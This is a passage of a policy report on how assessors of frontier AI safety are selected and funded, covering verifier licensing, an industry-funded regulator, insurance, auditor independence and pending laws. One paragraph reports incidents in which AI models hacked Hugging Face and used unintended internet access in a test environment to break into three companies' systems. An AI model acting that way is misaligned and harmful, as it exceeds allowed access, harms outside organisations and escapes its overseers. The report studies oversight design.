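The money still comes from the industry, and a fund that needs developers' goodwill may avoid assessors they dislike, even if no single developer has a veto. If five developers contributed equally and one left in anger, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget. The concern is greater because the proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, set up the fund.

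The best solution is to make developers' contributions compulsory. A voluntary fund would be much weaker, because a developer could withdraw its money after an unfavorable report. Under the 2003 settlement, American banks had to buy outside stock research, and an independent consultant made the final choice of what to buy.

### Licensed verifiers

Another approach is to let private organisations with a government licence compete to verify developers' safety. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and a nonprofit called Fathom turned a version of it into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than specialists do, and that rules written into law would soon be out of date.

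Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, made the case with Hadfield after two incidents came to light in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that a contractor's mistake had given one of its test environments internet access months before, and that its models had used it to get into the systems of three other companies. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that no independent institution would have found these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This is a strong argument for outside verification, but it doesn't explain why the developer should pick the verifier.

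AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers choosing and paying the organisations that certify them, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Developers would typically do this under the leading proposals.

Fathom emphasises that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work turned out to be poor. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't made.

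Losing a licence is worse for a verifier than losing a client, but the threat of losing it deters leniency only if someone is likely to discover the lenient report. Suppose such a report earns a verifier an extra $500,000 and its licence is worth $30 million. With an 8% chance of discovery, the expected loss would be $2.4 million, and leniency wouldn't pay. If only a catastrophe could expose the report and the chance of one were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $30,000, which is less than the verifier gains from leniency. Repeat checks would raise the chance of discovering a lenient report before a catastrophe.

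The exemption could also encourage a verifier to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot. The government already has to keep a list of licence holders, so it could remove most of the selection problem by assigning licence holders to developers at random and setting the fee.

### An industry-funded regulator

On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision and is funded by the industry. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but developers would later need to take part to release a model in the United States. On July 17,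 Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

Such a body could choose the testers, so a developer couldn't pick its own. But the industry would still fund it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this to issuer-paid credit ratings. FINRA tries to address the problem by giving public members more board seats than industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues note that this may not be enough because public members' interests can shift over time.

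They would instead use only money from outside the industry to pay for deciding what counts as safe. Developers would fund shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would run the evaluations. Many payment plans leave out access to models. Under this one, developers would sign multi-year agreements that tied their funding to access, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

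The body would also hold the secrets of every leading developer, making it an obvious target for spies. If officials classified its findings to protect them, the public might learn very little. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which results would be public, which would go only to the developer and which would be secret.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire a strict assessor. German businesses did something similar after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. According to Tech Policy Press, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

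Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, but an AI catastrophe might have no precedent. It could also cost far more than any policy would cover. Suppose a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. Halving that chance would save the public an average of $50 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for even one basic assessment.

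*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore expects insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and notes that some insurers are trying to exclude AI from their policies. A government could require much larger policies or make developers share losses above a certain amount, as American nuclear operators do. Sharing losses would give developers a reason to worry about each other's safety. But insurers pay only for harm the developer is legally liable for, so the scheme also depends on clear liability rules.

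Insurers would still need assessors. Freedman and Hadfield argue that an insurance market for catastrophic AI risk is hard to start because insurers have no trusted outside source of information about it. On this view, insurers could be customers for licensed verification rather than an alternative to it. A verifier working for the insurer would have more reason to be accurate than one working for the developer, at least about losses the insurer would have to cover.

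### Government institutes and donors

Government institutes charge developers no fees and can be much larger than private assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with up to about 50 people at METR and 20 at Apollo Research. Public institutes can also use classified information, for example about biological weapons.

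Critics worry that a government that wants its AI companies to win will pressure its own testers. In 2025 both the British and the American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. This showed that ministers could change an institute's priorities, though not that anyone had changed a test result. A law could protect an institute by fixing its budget for several years, limiting ministers' power to dismiss its head and requiring it to publish its findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes public reporting by government testers as uncommon and limited, with UK AISI a partial exception, so requiring publication would be a real change.

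Philanthropic funding doesn't depend on ministers or fees, but donors have interests too, such as shares in developers or a belief that AI is dangerous. Even a donor who attaches no conditions helps decide which organisations survive to write reports. Several donors with different views would help, as would multi-year grants that can't be cancelled, but neither would force a developer to give assessors access. Donors may be more useful funding repeat checks on assessors paid by others, which wouldn't require them to support the whole field.

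Public and charitable money could also be combined with random assignment of assessors to developers. A minister or donor who doesn't know the pairings in advance has less opportunity to arrange a convenient one.

### Auditors' shares and an overseer

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which the nonprofit AVERI led, has the most detailed recommendations on what assessors may own and who should supervise them. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, so people who might sell audits or insurance helped write it. Not every co-author endorses every claim.

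The paper recommends that the lead auditor hold no direct shares in the company under audit. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them. A total ban might leave too few auditors, because many experts acquired shares when they worked for developers and can't easily sell them while the companies are private. Indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes a developer, would need separate rules. The compromise keeps experts available, but it relies on disclosure for the rest of the team, including the people who run the tests.

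An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client. In other fields, the warning level is typically reached when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI assessor paid equally by five developers would get 20% of its income from each. It would need seven equal clients to bring each one's share below 15%, and more than ten to bring it below 10%. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that assessors could take on other kinds of work. Consulting for the same developers would make the problem worse, and the paper calls for a strict separation between audits and other services.

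The paper proposes a nonprofit to supervise the assessors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The government would give final approval to its standards. The nonprofit could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. One suggested way to inspect an audit is to have a separate auditor repeat the work with the same access, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. To prevent capture, much of the nonprofit's board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, which would make it harder for any one government to apply political pressure.

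The paper acknowledges that such a body would address only part of the problem if developers still chose their auditors, because the auditors would hope for future work. It considers payment by insurers or regulators especially promising but doesn't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence. For the two highest of its four levels of assurance, which aren't yet feasible, it requires that someone other than the developer pay. The paper calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

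### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws and bills on AI assessment takes the choice of assessor away from the developer.

| Rule | Status | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with annual audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | In effect for developers that sign it | The developer | Left to the developer and evaluator |
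| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill in Congress | The developer | The developer, but not according to the result |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Bill in Congress | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer |

The Illinois law is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Legislators could use that year to add rules on who appoints the auditor.

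Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. The shortage of evaluators may therefore let developers avoid these evaluations. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and Chinese developers had not signed when the paper appeared in January 2026.

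One of the two separate checks in the FRONTIER Act would be an annual audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The bill's definitions don't explain "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether the term would cover a business relationship such as Apollo Research's planned software sales.

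The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would still choose its verifier, but it couldn't suppress an unfavourable report before officials saw it. Applicants for a licence would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, which may be difficult because their main clients will be a handful of AI companies.

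Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the bill's introduction in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by then.

States have tried similar ideas. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. In California, SB 813, a bill that offered protection from some lawsuits, failed in 2026. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

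According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas including auditing. If Congress passed it in that form, it could override the Illinois requirement before the first audit.
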